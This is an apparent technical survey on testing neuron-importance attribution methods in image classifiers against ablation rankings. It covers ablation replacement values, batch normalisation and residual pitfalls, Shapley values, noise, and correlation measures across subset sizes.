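Averaging over images raises a similar question about signs. If a channel scores +3 on one photograph and −2.9 on another, the average is 0.05 and the average absolute value is 2.95. The average estimates how ablation changes the average target over the two photographs, while the average absolute value estimates the size of the change on a typical photograph, regardless of direction. Taking the absolute value for each photograph is legitimate because each has its own ablation run, whereas the positions of a channel share one. The ablation ranking should follow the same rule, since comparing average absolute scores with average signed effects would penalise a method for a mismatch that the tester introduced.

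A score that covers both multiple positions and multiple images is therefore computed by summing over positions, then taking the absolute value if the measure used to judge the ranking does, and finally averaging over images. The 2016 pruning score follows this order but takes the mean over positions instead of the sum.

Signed averages have another problem when the target is the loss. Training ends near a point where the loss gradient of each parameter, averaged over the training images, is about zero. A gate's gradient is the sum of weight × gradient over the kernel's parameters, so its average is also about zero for every channel. A ranking by signed average would therefore be mostly noise. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute value for each image before averaging. If the signed values follow a normal distribution around zero, the average absolute value is about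 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the score measures how much the channel's effect varies between images. Molchanov and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when they summed weight × gradient over large groups of parameters before squaring. The resulting scores correlated very poorly with the true change in loss, which they attributed to average gradients tending to zero at convergence.

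A class logit does not have this problem, because training does not drive its average gradient to zero. The signed average over bedroom photographs therefore remains informative for ranking channels by their effect on the *bedroom* logit. Channels with opposite effects on different photographs rank lower because their average effect really is small.

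## Building the ablation ranking

A test of importance scores needs ablation effects to compare them with. For one layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the target, such as the *bedroom* logit, and the images, such as 50 photographs of bedrooms.
2. Choose the value that will replace an ablated neuron's activation, and the exact place in the network where the replacement happens.
3. Choose the outcome, meaning the quantity that will show the damage. It can be the target itself or something else, such as accuracy.
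4. Run every image through the intact network, record the outcome and store the layer's activations.
5. For each neuron and each image, replace the neuron's activation at every position, run the rest of the network (a tail pass) and record the outcome again.
6. Subtract the new outcome from the old one, or the other way round for the loss, which rises with damage. Average over the images and sort the neurons.

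The weights stay fixed throughout, but the choices in the first three steps can reorder the neurons as much as switching attribution methods can.

### What replaces the activation

The usual replacements are zero, the neuron's mean over a dataset, its activation on another image, and its activation on a reference image. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on language models, explains the first two by splitting an activation into its mean and its deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Channel B in the earlier five-channel example has a nearly constant activation, so it could rank first under zero ablation and last under mean ablation. Both results are correct, since later layers may depend on the constant even though it carries no information about the photograph.

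This matters more when the neurons' mean activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in performance that zero and mean ablation cause in seven language models. The two drops had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in the five models whose means are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often are not. After a ReLU, any neuron that is ever active has a positive mean, so image classifiers probably resemble GPT-2 in this respect.

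Mean ablation also requires choosing the images to average over. The mean over bedroom photographs includes the average response to a bed, which is mostly absent from the mean over all photographs. The mean can be one number for the whole channel or one for each position, as in the experiments by Morcos and colleagues. Using separate means for each position preserves spatial patterns such as stronger responses near the centre.

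Replacing a neuron's activation map with its map from another photograph avoids artificial values but brings in that photograph's content. Using the map from a reference image, such as a black one, measures what the neuron contributes beyond its response to an empty picture. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated neurons this way because their scores also measure contributions relative to the black image.

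To see how much each replacement changes a neuron's activation, suppose the activation is 0 on 90% of images, 10 on the other 10%, and 2 on the black reference image (these numbers are invented).

| Replacement | Images on which the activation changes | Average size of change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Dataset mean (1.0) | 100% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Activation on a random image | 18% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
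| Activation on the black image (2.0) | 100% | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean always gives the smallest root-mean-square change of any constant, and resampling from random images always gives √2 times as much. But zero ablation leaves 90% of the images unchanged, while mean ablation gives the neuron a weak activation on every image. When many neurons are fixed at their means, later layers receive a mixture of weak activations that no photograph would produce. This may explain why Morcos and colleagues found zero ablation less damaging than mean ablation as they removed more and more neurons from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

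Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the network needed, while spoofing inserts false information, either by making the input look like some other input or by combining signals that never occurred together in training. To minimize spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that damages the model's predictions least, a method they call optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, none of which does less damage than the best one.

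Li and Janson measured the damage on sentences in which GPT-2 has to predict who received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A counterfactual for a photograph would have to be something like the same bedroom without the bed, which is much harder to produce than a sentence with different names. Given the CIFAR-10 result, zero ablation may also do relatively better in networks with ReLUs than it did in GPT-2.

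Different replacements sometimes produce nearly the same ranking. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), resampling did more damage than the original ablation in seven of a vision network's 12 blocks and no less in the other five, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. However, a block is much larger than a channel, and 12 blocks are easier to rank consistently than 2,048 channels.

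Every replacement can give later layers unusual inputs. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this happens under a wide range of interventions, and it may be harmless or may activate parts of the network that were inactive on the original input. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) repeatedly removed the active neurons with the lowest gradient × activation from VGG-16 until 10% of all neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive on the original image and became active only because of the removals. The procedure was designed to expose this problem, and removing a single neuron disturbs a network far less, but the result is a good reason to be careful when ablating large sets.

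### Batch normalisation and residual blocks

Many convolutional networks have a batch normalisation step between the convolution and the ReLU. For each channel, it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. If a channel is ablated by setting it to zero before this step, it does not stay zero. With μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the zero becomes 2.5, so the "removed" channel has a constant positive activation everywhere. Setting the channel to zero after the ReLU avoids this.

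Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters by setting the bias to minus infinity, which makes the ReLU output zero. This fails if batch normalisation follows the biased convolution and γ is negative, because the ReLU's input then goes to plus infinity. The network should also be in evaluation mode, which keeps μ and σ fixed. In training mode, batch normalisation recomputes them from the current images, so rescaling in the later layers would partly cancel the effect of the ablation.

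The importance score has to be computed at the same point in the network as the ablation. Before batch normalisation, gradient × activation estimates the effect of setting the convolution's output to zero, while after the ReLU it estimates the effect of setting the ReLU's output to zero, which silences the channel. These interventions are quite different in the example above.

Residual networks raise a similar problem. A residual block adds its input, carried by a skip connection, to the output of its convolutions. Suppose that in one channel the skip connection carries 4 and the convolutions add −1, so the block's output is 3. Zeroing the convolutions' contribution raises the channel to 4, but zeroing the block's output lowers it to 0. If the target increases with this channel, the first ablation raises the target and the second lowers it.

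Ablating a channel in the output of a residual block removes everything that earlier blocks have added to that channel, and the next block may add to it again. The result measures the importance of the channel's accumulated content at that point in the network. Measuring one kernel's contribution requires ablating its output before it is added to the skip connection.

### What to record

The logit is the simplest outcome, and the right one if the scores estimate contributions to a logit. But it makes a neuron that moves all the logits together look important, a problem that Shrikumar and colleagues corrected for in their scores. Suppose that removing channel P lowers every class's logit by 2, while removing channel Q lowers only the *bedroom* logit, by 1. P ranks first by logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore also record the outcome as the top logit minus the mean logit over all classes,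 which gives P an effect of zero and puts Q first.

The loss is also unaffected by shifts that all logits share, but it gives uncertain images far more weight. If the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct class, lowering that class's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.62. If the probability is 0.999, the same change raises the loss by only 0.0017. A ranking by average loss therefore depends mostly on difficult images.

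Accuracy is easy to understand but too coarse for ranking single neurons. With 50 photographs it can take only 51 values, so many channels in a layer of 2,048 will tie, most of them probably with no change in accuracy. It works better when many neurons are ablated together. Accuracy over all classes can also hide effects that are clear within a class. Zhou and colleagues compared removing a channel with removing a random direction, which they did by rotating the layer's activations and setting one coordinate to zero. Removing a channel concentrated the damage on particular classes much more, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

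If the target is a later neuron, the outcome can be its activation or the overlap between two sets of image patches, those that activate it most before the ablation and those that do so after.

Signed effects suit a tool that shows which neurons support a class, and absolute effects suit one that shows which neurons matter in either direction. If the replacements are random, effects should be averaged over several draws for the same photograph before taking the absolute value. Otherwise, a neuron whose replacements are equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 1 gets an effect of 1, although its expected effect is zero.

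### Matching the score to the ablation

If an ablation replaces the activation *z* by *r*, the first-order estimate of its effect is

*g*·(*z* − *r*)

Gradient × activation is the special case of *r* = 0. If the gradient is 1, the activation is 2 and the neuron's mean is 3, gradient × activation is 2, but replacing the activation with the mean raises the target and has an effect of −1. The score has the wrong sign because it estimates the effect of replacing the activation with zero. For IG, the path should start at *r*, and for conductance and DeepLIFT, the reference should be the image that supplies the replacement. With random replacements, *g*·(*z* − *r*) averages to *g*·(*z* − mean) over many draws, so to first order a score computed relative to the mean also suits resampling.

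Published tests do not always use the same baseline for attribution and ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for conductance but ablate filters to zero. If a filter is active on the black image, conductance and ablation measure changes from different activation levels, and the test counts any resulting disagreement against conductance.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured the effect of such a mismatch in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types. The model has 604 kinds of connection between cell types, and all connections of one kind share the same strength. Dhawan removed each kind in turn in ten trained versions of the model, replacing its signal with zero, with its mean over other film clips, or with the signal from a different stimulus. He then measured the relative change in the motion the model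 detected for two moving stripe patterns, the second of which flips contrast at every step. Because the experiment covered all 604 kinds, it gave a complete ranking of single ablations to compare the scores with.

The first-order score multiplies the gradient by the connection's strength, which makes it the counterpart of gradient × activation. The next table shows how well this score and IG each correlate with the ablation effects (Spearman, averaged over the ten versions). Each cell gives the result for the ordinary pattern, then for the pattern with flipping contrast.

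| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement used in the ablation | First-order score | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Zero | Mean over other clips | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.01 |
| Mean over other clips | Mean over other clips | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.39 |
| Zero | Signal from the other stimulus | 0.28, −0.03 | 0.22, −0.06 |
| Signal from the other stimulus | Signal from the other stimulus | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.12 |

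Even with the same method and model, a mismatch reduces the first-order score's result from excellent to almost nothing. IG does worse than the first-order score in every matched comparison, as expected when the ablations remove one connection at a time.

The mismatch affected the top of the ranking much less. Averaged over both patterns, when the ablation used the mean, the mismatched first-order score placed about 10 of the 20 most important connections in its top 20, compared with about 13 for the matched score. A random connection from the true top 20 outranked a random connection from outside it 93% of the time with the mismatched score and 97% with the matched one. Correlation over the full list depends heavily on the many connections with small effects, and the choice of replacement largely determines their order.

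Flyvis is a recurrent model that processes film clips, not an image classifier, and Dhawan ablated connections instead of channels, so the size of the drop may be quite different in ResNet-50. But the formula above applies to any network, so a mismatch should cause some drop wherever neurons have means far from zero.

Dhawan also warns against replacing a signal by its own average over the clip under test, because that average still contains information about the clip. A search that used this replacement found 16 small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour. In 13 of them, no path led from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so these sets could only have worked because the averages supplied information about the clip. The equivalent mistake in an image classifier is to replace a channel's map by its average over positions on the same photograph. ResNet-50,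 for example, averages each map of its last convolutional layer before computing the logits. Making the replacement in that layer would therefore leave the logits unchanged, and every channel in the layer would seem unimportant.

### Redundant neurons

Removing neurons one at a time can miss the importance of neurons that duplicate each other. In the earlier example, min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1) at *y*₁ = *y*₂ = 1, removing either neuron alone has an effect of 0, but removing both lowers the target from 1 to 0. Gradient × activation also scores each neuron 0, while IG scores each 0.5.

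If we add a third neuron with a small effect of its own, the target becomes min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1) + 0.1*y*₃, with *y*₃ = 1.

| | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| IG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Gradient × activation matches the single-ablation ranking perfectly, and IG reverses it. But suppose a tool shows the top two neurons and a user removes both. Removing IG's top two lowers the target from 1.1 to 0.1. Removing the top two by single ablation, which are *y*₃ and either of the others, lowers it only to 1.0. IG scores badly on single ablation here because it shares the credit between neurons that can stand in for each other.

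Language models contain components like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for parts of GPT-2 that act as backups when other parts are missing. Single ablation separated backups from other components with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75 across four replacement values (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a better replacement value does not solve the problem. Ranking by joint ablation reached 0.94 to 0.97 with the same four values. *FlyHack* provides similar evidence. In that study, Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest single-ablation effects and set the others to zero. The median number needed to reproduce most of the model's behaviour was 320 out of 604.

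### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes redundancy into account by measuring each neuron's contribution in the company of many different sets of other neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to convolutional filters. If *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the neurons in *S* are intact, the value of neuron *i* is

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

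where *S* contains the neurons that come before *i* in the ordering. For min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1), whichever neuron comes first raises the target from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orderings, so each gets 0.5.

IG matches the Shapley values here because the two neurons are interchangeable. If *y*₂ is only 0.5, however, the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25 and the IG scores are 0.67 and 0.33. Khakzar and colleagues describe IG from a reference of zero as the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that can change gradually. Using Shapley values as the yardstick can therefore favour IG, just as single ablation favours gradient × activation. Single ablation is the better yardstick for a tool that shows users what would happen without a particular neuron. If a tool presents its neurons as jointly accounting for a prediction, the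 yardstick has to involve removing neurons in groups.

Computing exact Shapley values for a layer of *N* neurons means considering 2ᴺ⁻¹ sets of other neurons for each one, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by sampling. In each round, they remove the filters one by one in random order, replacing each filter's output with its mean, and record how much the performance drops at each step. When the performance falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that round. They average each filter's contributions over many rounds. To save time, they keep sampling only the filters that might still fall either inside or outside the top 100.

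The estimate still takes a lot of computation. On SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed just under 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. Each sample requires measuring the network's performance on a batch of images, whereas single ablation needs only one such measurement per filter.

Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3, which has 17,216, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. Removing 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed 30 filters, or about twice as many when they chose filters by conductance. Part of that gap may be due to the target, because Shapley values can measure a filter's contribution to accuracy directly, whereas conductance needs a target with a useful gradient, which accuracy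 does not have. For four individual classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing those with the largest effects when ablated alone. This is expected if some filters are redundant, because the test removes filters in groups.

Two other experiments by Ghorbani and Zou show how the choice of outcome and sign affects a ranking. In the first, they computed Shapley values for an adversary's success in fooling Inception-v3 with slightly altered images. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy. In the second, they removed filters with strongly negative values from a network that classifies faces by gender, which raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. A ranking by absolute value would have mixed these harmful filters with the most useful ones.

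### Noise in the ranking

Ablation effects averaged over 50 photographs would differ somewhat on another 50. Building the ranking twice, on separate images, and correlating the two results shows how much the choice of images matters. Molchanov and colleagues did this with training and test images. This correlation, called the reliability, limits how well any score can match the ablation ranking.

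To see why, write the measured effect of each neuron as *e* = *t* + *n*, where *t* is the true effect and *n* is noise unrelated to it. Across neurons, the reliability is the share of the variance in *e* that comes from *t*. The correlation between *t* and *e* is the square root of that share. If the reliability is 0.8, a score that equals the true effect for every neuron correlates with the measured effects at only √0.8, or about 0.89. A method that reaches 0.85 is then close to perfect, and a difference between 0.86 and 0.88 may not mean much. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

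Averaging the results from the two sets of images reduces the noise. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.8, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or 0.89, and the limit rises to 0.94.

This limit holds when the scores and the ablation effects come from different images. When they come from the same images, both depend on the same chance features of the sample, so the correlation can exceed the limit. Using the same images is the right way to test how well a score approximates ablation on those images, but it can't show that the ranking will apply to new photographs of the class.

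Some rankings made from one image carry over to other images of the same class. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) used one annotated photograph of a Birman cat to rank the channels that feed the final part of an image classifier. Setting channels to zero in this order on other Birman photographs lowered the class probability, and the drop clearly differed between the orders tested. However, this test removed many top-ranked channels for only one breed, so it does not show that channels with neighbouring ranks are in the right order.

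Repeating the ablation on the same images does not show how much the ranking depends on the choice of images. Dhawan ran every intervention three times, and the lowest rank correlation between two runs in any condition was 0.98, with the same top 20 each time. The small differences came from the graphics processor's arithmetic, so they don't indicate how the ranking would change with other film clips. Even so, Dhawan does not interpret the order of connections with effects near zero. The same caution makes sense for image classifiers, where many neurons have almost no effect and a little noise is enough to reorder them.

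### Ablation and retraining

A reliable ranking can still fail to predict what happens after the network changes, and pruning usually ends with retraining. Molchanov and colleagues used an "oracle" ranking as their reference, on the assumption that the best parts to remove are those whose removal raises the loss least. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (Feng, Tao and Wang, 2024) tested whether a low loss right after pruning leads to high accuracy after retraining.

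In three standard convolutional networks, they removed many random selections of filters, generally half of each layer, and retrained each pruned network. If the assumption held, Kendall's τ between the loss before retraining and the accuracy afterwards would be clearly negative, and they required a value below −0.2. They found 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18, where the correlation was slightly in the opposite direction. In VGG19, 71% of the random selections had better accuracy after retraining than the selection with the lowest loss before retraining.

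The assumption held better when they removed less. In a very small network for recognising handwritten digits, they could try every possible selection. Removing 20% of one convolutional layer gave values between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. Removing half of all three layers gave −0.14.

These results are a serious problem for pruning methods that involve retraining, but they do not make ablation a bad measure for interpretability, because an interpretability tool describes the network as it is, with no retraining between the ablation and the measurement. Feng and colleagues note that pruning by estimated loss still beats simpler criteria when no retraining follows. The experiment also compared random selections of half the filters, so it provides little evidence about the order of single neurons.

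In an ablation ranking, a neuron is "important" if the network, with its current weights, depends on it. The other neurons may be able to take over its function after a short period of retraining. Accuracy after pruning and retraining is therefore a poor test of attribution scores, since it depends largely on how well the remaining neurons can adapt.

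## Measuring agreement across subset sizes

Judging importance scores against an ablation ranking requires a measure of agreement. Researchers use several, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. The result also depends on how many neurons researchers remove at once, because scores that predict the effect of removing one neuron may not predict the effect of removing 50.

### Four measures of agreement

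Suppose a layer has *N* neurons with importance scores *s*ᵢ and ablation effects *e*ᵢ, whose means are *s̄* and *ē*. Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*e*ᵢ − *ē*) / √( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² · Σᵢ (*e*ᵢ − *ē*)² )

Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of effects against scores follows a straight line. Doubling all the scores does not change it. Because it uses the values themselves rather than their ranks, a few neurons with very large effects can dominate the result.

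Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / (*N*(*N*² − 1))

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between neuron *i*'s two ranks. It measures whether higher scores go with larger effects, whatever the shape of the relationship. Molchanov and colleagues used it in 2016 to compare pruning scores with their oracle, and checked that a random ranking gave a correlation of 0.0.

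Kendall's coefficient measures how often the two orderings agree about which of two neurons comes first. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both lists and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, it equals (*C* − *D*) divided by the number of pairs. A value of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order. Feng and colleagues chose it over Pearson and Spearman because it counts pairs directly. (Papers usually write this coefficient as τ, but here τ alone always means the subset size.)

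Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* neurons with the largest effects that are also among the *k* with the highest scores. It measures whether a tool that shows *k* neurons shows the right ones. Some papers instead report an F1 score, which equals top-*k* overlap when the two lists are the same length. Cao and colleagues got an F1 of 0.72 between their lists for ResNet-50 and those from another method, so the lists had 72% of their neurons in common. Chance agreement is *k*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of neurons ranked. This is 0.8% for 16 neurons out of 2,048 but 60% for three out of five.

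Suppose ablation ranks five neurons in the order A, B, C, D, E, with effects of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two methods each swap one pair of consecutive neurons in this ranking. Both assign scores of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from first to last in their own rankings.

| Order by score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C, E | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
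| B, A, C, D, E | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

In both orders, two neurons are one rank out of place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, which gives a Kendall coefficient of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Yet only the first method ranks the most important neuron first. Pearson's correlation differs so much between the methods because A's effect is far larger than the others. With effects and scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would be 0.9 for both methods. A tool that shows three neurons should use the second method, even though its Pearson correlation is much lower.

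In a large layer, a rank correlation depends very little on the top of the list. If the first 16 of 2,048 neurons swap places with the next 16, Spearman's ρ stays above 0.9999 and Kendall's coefficient above 0.999, but a tool that shows only the top 16 would show none of the right neurons.

The two kinds of correlation differ in *RePr* (Prakash, Storer and colleagues, 2018), which scores each filter by how much its weights overlap with those of the other filters in its layer. *RePr* compares this score with the drop in accuracy after removing each filter, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.38 for the values and 0.58 for the ranks. Prakash and colleagues consider the rank correlation more meaningful because they want to find the weakest filters. That is reasonable for their purpose, since weak filters have small effects that hardly influence a correlation of values. A tool that displays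 the *k* strongest neurons should be tested on top-*k* overlap for that *k*, with a rank correlation as additional information.

### Ties

Both lists can contain many ties. After a ReLU, every neuron that is inactive on an image has a gradient × activation of exactly 0. Coarse outcomes, such as accuracy on 50 photographs or the overlap between two sets of 50 image patches, produce ties among the effects. Many other neurons are nearly tied. Molchanov and colleagues found many channels whose removal barely changed the loss.

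For Spearman's ρ, tied neurons share the average of the ranks they occupy, and one then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks, because the shortcut formula is no longer exact. For Kendall's coefficient, the version that allows for ties is

τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √( (*P* − *T*ₛ)(*P* − *T*ₑ) )

where *P* is the number of pairs, *T*ₛ the number tied in score and *T*ₑ the number tied in effect.

Suppose the effects are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the scores are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. No pair is in the wrong order, but three of the ten pairs are tied in effect. τ-b is 7/√(10 × 7), or 0.84, and Spearman's ρ is 0.89. These are the highest values that scores without ties can reach for these effects.

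Sorting can also create false agreement when items are tied. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, which here is by channel number. If the same 1,000 channels have a score of 0 and an effect of 0, such a function puts them in the same order in both lists, and a correlation computed from list positions counts this as agreement. Library functions for Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b usually handle ties correctly, but ties in top-*k* lists must be handled separately. If the cut-off falls within a group of tied channels, one can break the ties at random many times and average the overlap.

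### From single neurons to sets

All four measures can compare scores with single ablations. To find out whether the scores also predict what several neurons do together, researchers remove random sets of neurons:

1. Choose a target and compute every neuron's importance score with each method under test.
2. Choose several subset sizes τ, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50.
3. For each τ, draw random sets of τ neurons from the layer, for example 500 of them. For τ = 1, simply use every neuron once.
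4. For each method, add up the scores of the neurons in each set.
5. Ablate all the neurons of a set at once and record the effect. Do this for every set.
6. For each τ, correlate the sums with the effects.
7. Repeat for other targets, average the correlations for each τ, and plot them against τ.

The correlation has to be computed separately for each target and then averaged, because one target may have effects ten times as large as another's. A correlation over all targets together would partly measure these differences in size.

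This test is based on a property that Ancona and colleagues call Sensitivity-*n*. A method has it if the scores of any *n* features add up to exactly the change in the target when those features are set to zero. When *n* is the total number of features, Sensitivity-*n* is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies. Removing features one at a time and using the effects as scores satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Since no method they studied has the property for every *n* in a nonlinear network, Ancona and colleagues measure how close each one comes. For each *n*, they draw 100 random sets of features, compute the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the changes in the target, and average over about 1,000 inputs. They vary *n* from 1 to about 80% of the features. The correlation is more lenient than the property, because it is still 1 when every score is twice too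 large.

Ancona and colleagues removed pixels and words. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ran the same kind of test on convolutional filters, including the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50. They set the weights of a random share of the filters to zero and recorded the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They also summed the signed scores and averaged the Pearson correlations over images.

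### If effects add up, the curve is flat

If neurons did not interact, the effect of ablating a set would always be the sum of the single ablation effects, and the Pearson correlation over all sets of τ neurons would be the same for every τ. Comparing the measured curve with this flat line makes its shape easier to interpret.

To prove this, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if neuron *i* is in the set and 0 otherwise. The chance that *X*ᵢ is 1 is *p* = τ/*N*, so the variance of *X*ᵢ is *p*(1 − *p*). All the *X*ᵢ add up to τ, which is fixed, so the variance of their sum is zero. This is possible only if the covariance of any two different *X*ᵢ is −*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). Write *A* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*X*ᵢ for the summed scores of the set and *B* = Σᵢ *e*ᵢ*X*ᵢ for its effect. Then

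Cov(*A*, *B*) = *p*(1 − *p*) · [ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*e*ᵢ − (1/(*N* − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ *s*ᵢ*e*ⱼ ]

and collecting terms gives

Cov(*A*, *B*) = τ(*N* − τ)/(*N*(*N* − 1)) · Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*e*ᵢ − *ē*)

The variances of *A* and *B* follow from the same formula, with *s* or *e* in both places, and contain the same factor in front. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances cancels this factor, which is the only part that contains τ. What remains is the Pearson correlation between the single scores and the single effects. (At τ = *N* there is only one set, so the correlation is undefined.)

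Rank correlations don't have this property. Take four neurons with scores of 1, 3, 4 and 5 and effects of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and assume the effects add up.

| Neurons per set | Possible sets | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

The scores rank the single neurons perfectly. But the second and third neurons together have a summed score of 7 and an effect of 5, while the first and fourth have a summed score of 6 and an effect of 11, so the summed scores rank these two sets in the wrong order. Spearman's ρ can therefore fall even when the neurons don't interact. Spearman's ρ is the right measure for the order of single neurons, but Pearson's correlation is better for interpreting how the curve changes with τ.

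### Why real curves fall

If the Pearson curve falls by more than sampling error can explain, the neurons' effects are not additive. This can happen because neurons interact, for example when one compensates for the loss of another, or because the outcome has reached a floor or ceiling. Suppose the outcome is an overlap that starts at 1, and removing each neuron lowers it by between 0.05 and 0.15. Removing any 20 neurons then brings the overlap to zero. Since all sets of that size have the same outcome, the correlation is undefined even for perfect scores. Plotting the average outcome against τ shows whether it has reached such a limit.

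Correlation can also rise with subset size. IG estimates the joint effect of neurons that can replace each other more accurately than their individual effects, so its correlation may improve as sets grow. Measurement error can also cause a rise. When the neurons' effects are additive, the spread of effects between sets grows with τ until the sets contain half the layer, while rounding error in the outcome stays about the same size, so the correlations are noisier for small sets.

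Using the single ablation effects as scores gives a useful comparison curve. If the effects are additive, the curve stays at 1 for every τ, so any drop measures how far the network departs from additivity, regardless of the attribution method's quality. Ancona and colleagues included this curve, with pixels or words in place of neurons, and the correlation decreased steadily with *n* in all their experiments. In a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly, all methods did equally well, with correlations near 1 for almost every *n*.

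There is similar evidence for convolutional filters. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed filters from VGG-16 one after another without retraining, in a fixed order based on the filters' single ablation effects. If the effects on the loss added up, the best order would start with filters whose removal lowers the loss most. Starting with the filters whose removal changes the loss least in either direction gave higher accuracy, which surprised them. They suggest that the large changes make the network increasingly unstable. (Since they plotted accuracy and not loss, this is not an exact test of additivity.)

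Interactions between filters can matter less when the sets contain only a few unimportant filters. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues tried every possible way to remove *k* of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small network. For small *k*, the best combination was not significantly better than removing filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage and then remeasuring the others. However, remeasuring after each removal accounts for some interactions, which a fixed list of scores cannot do.

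Shah and colleagues show that a list of scores can do well even where the single-ablation curve falls. They ablated many random sets of filters, 100,000 of them for ResNet-50, and used linear regression to find the scores whose sums best predict the outcomes. On new random sets, these fitted scores beat single ablation effects, conductance, internal influence and a first-order gradient score at every set size they tried. The network's response to removing many filters was therefore closer to additive than the single ablations suggest, but each filter's contribution differed from its effect in the intact network. When a gradient-based method does badly at some set size, its scores are part of the problem if fitted scores do well there, but if fitted scores also do badly, no list of scores can do much better.

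### Signed and absolute sums

When the outcome is a signed change in the target, the scores have to keep their signs, because neurons with opposite effects can cancel, just as positions in a channel can. When the outcome is only the size of the change, the correct prediction is |Σ*s*ᵢ|, taking the absolute value after the sum, not Σ|*s*ᵢ|. The two are equal for single neurons, so using the wrong one causes errors only in larger sets.

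Summing absolute scores can make the correlation drop sharply as the subset size τ grows. For example, if the effects add up, follow a normal distribution around zero, and the method predicts each one exactly, the correlation between Σ|*s*ᵢ| and the size of the joint effect is 1 for τ = 1, but in a large layer it falls to 0.22 for τ = 16 and 0.12 for τ = 50. Neither interactions nor errors in the scores cause this drop, although it looks like strong evidence of interactions.

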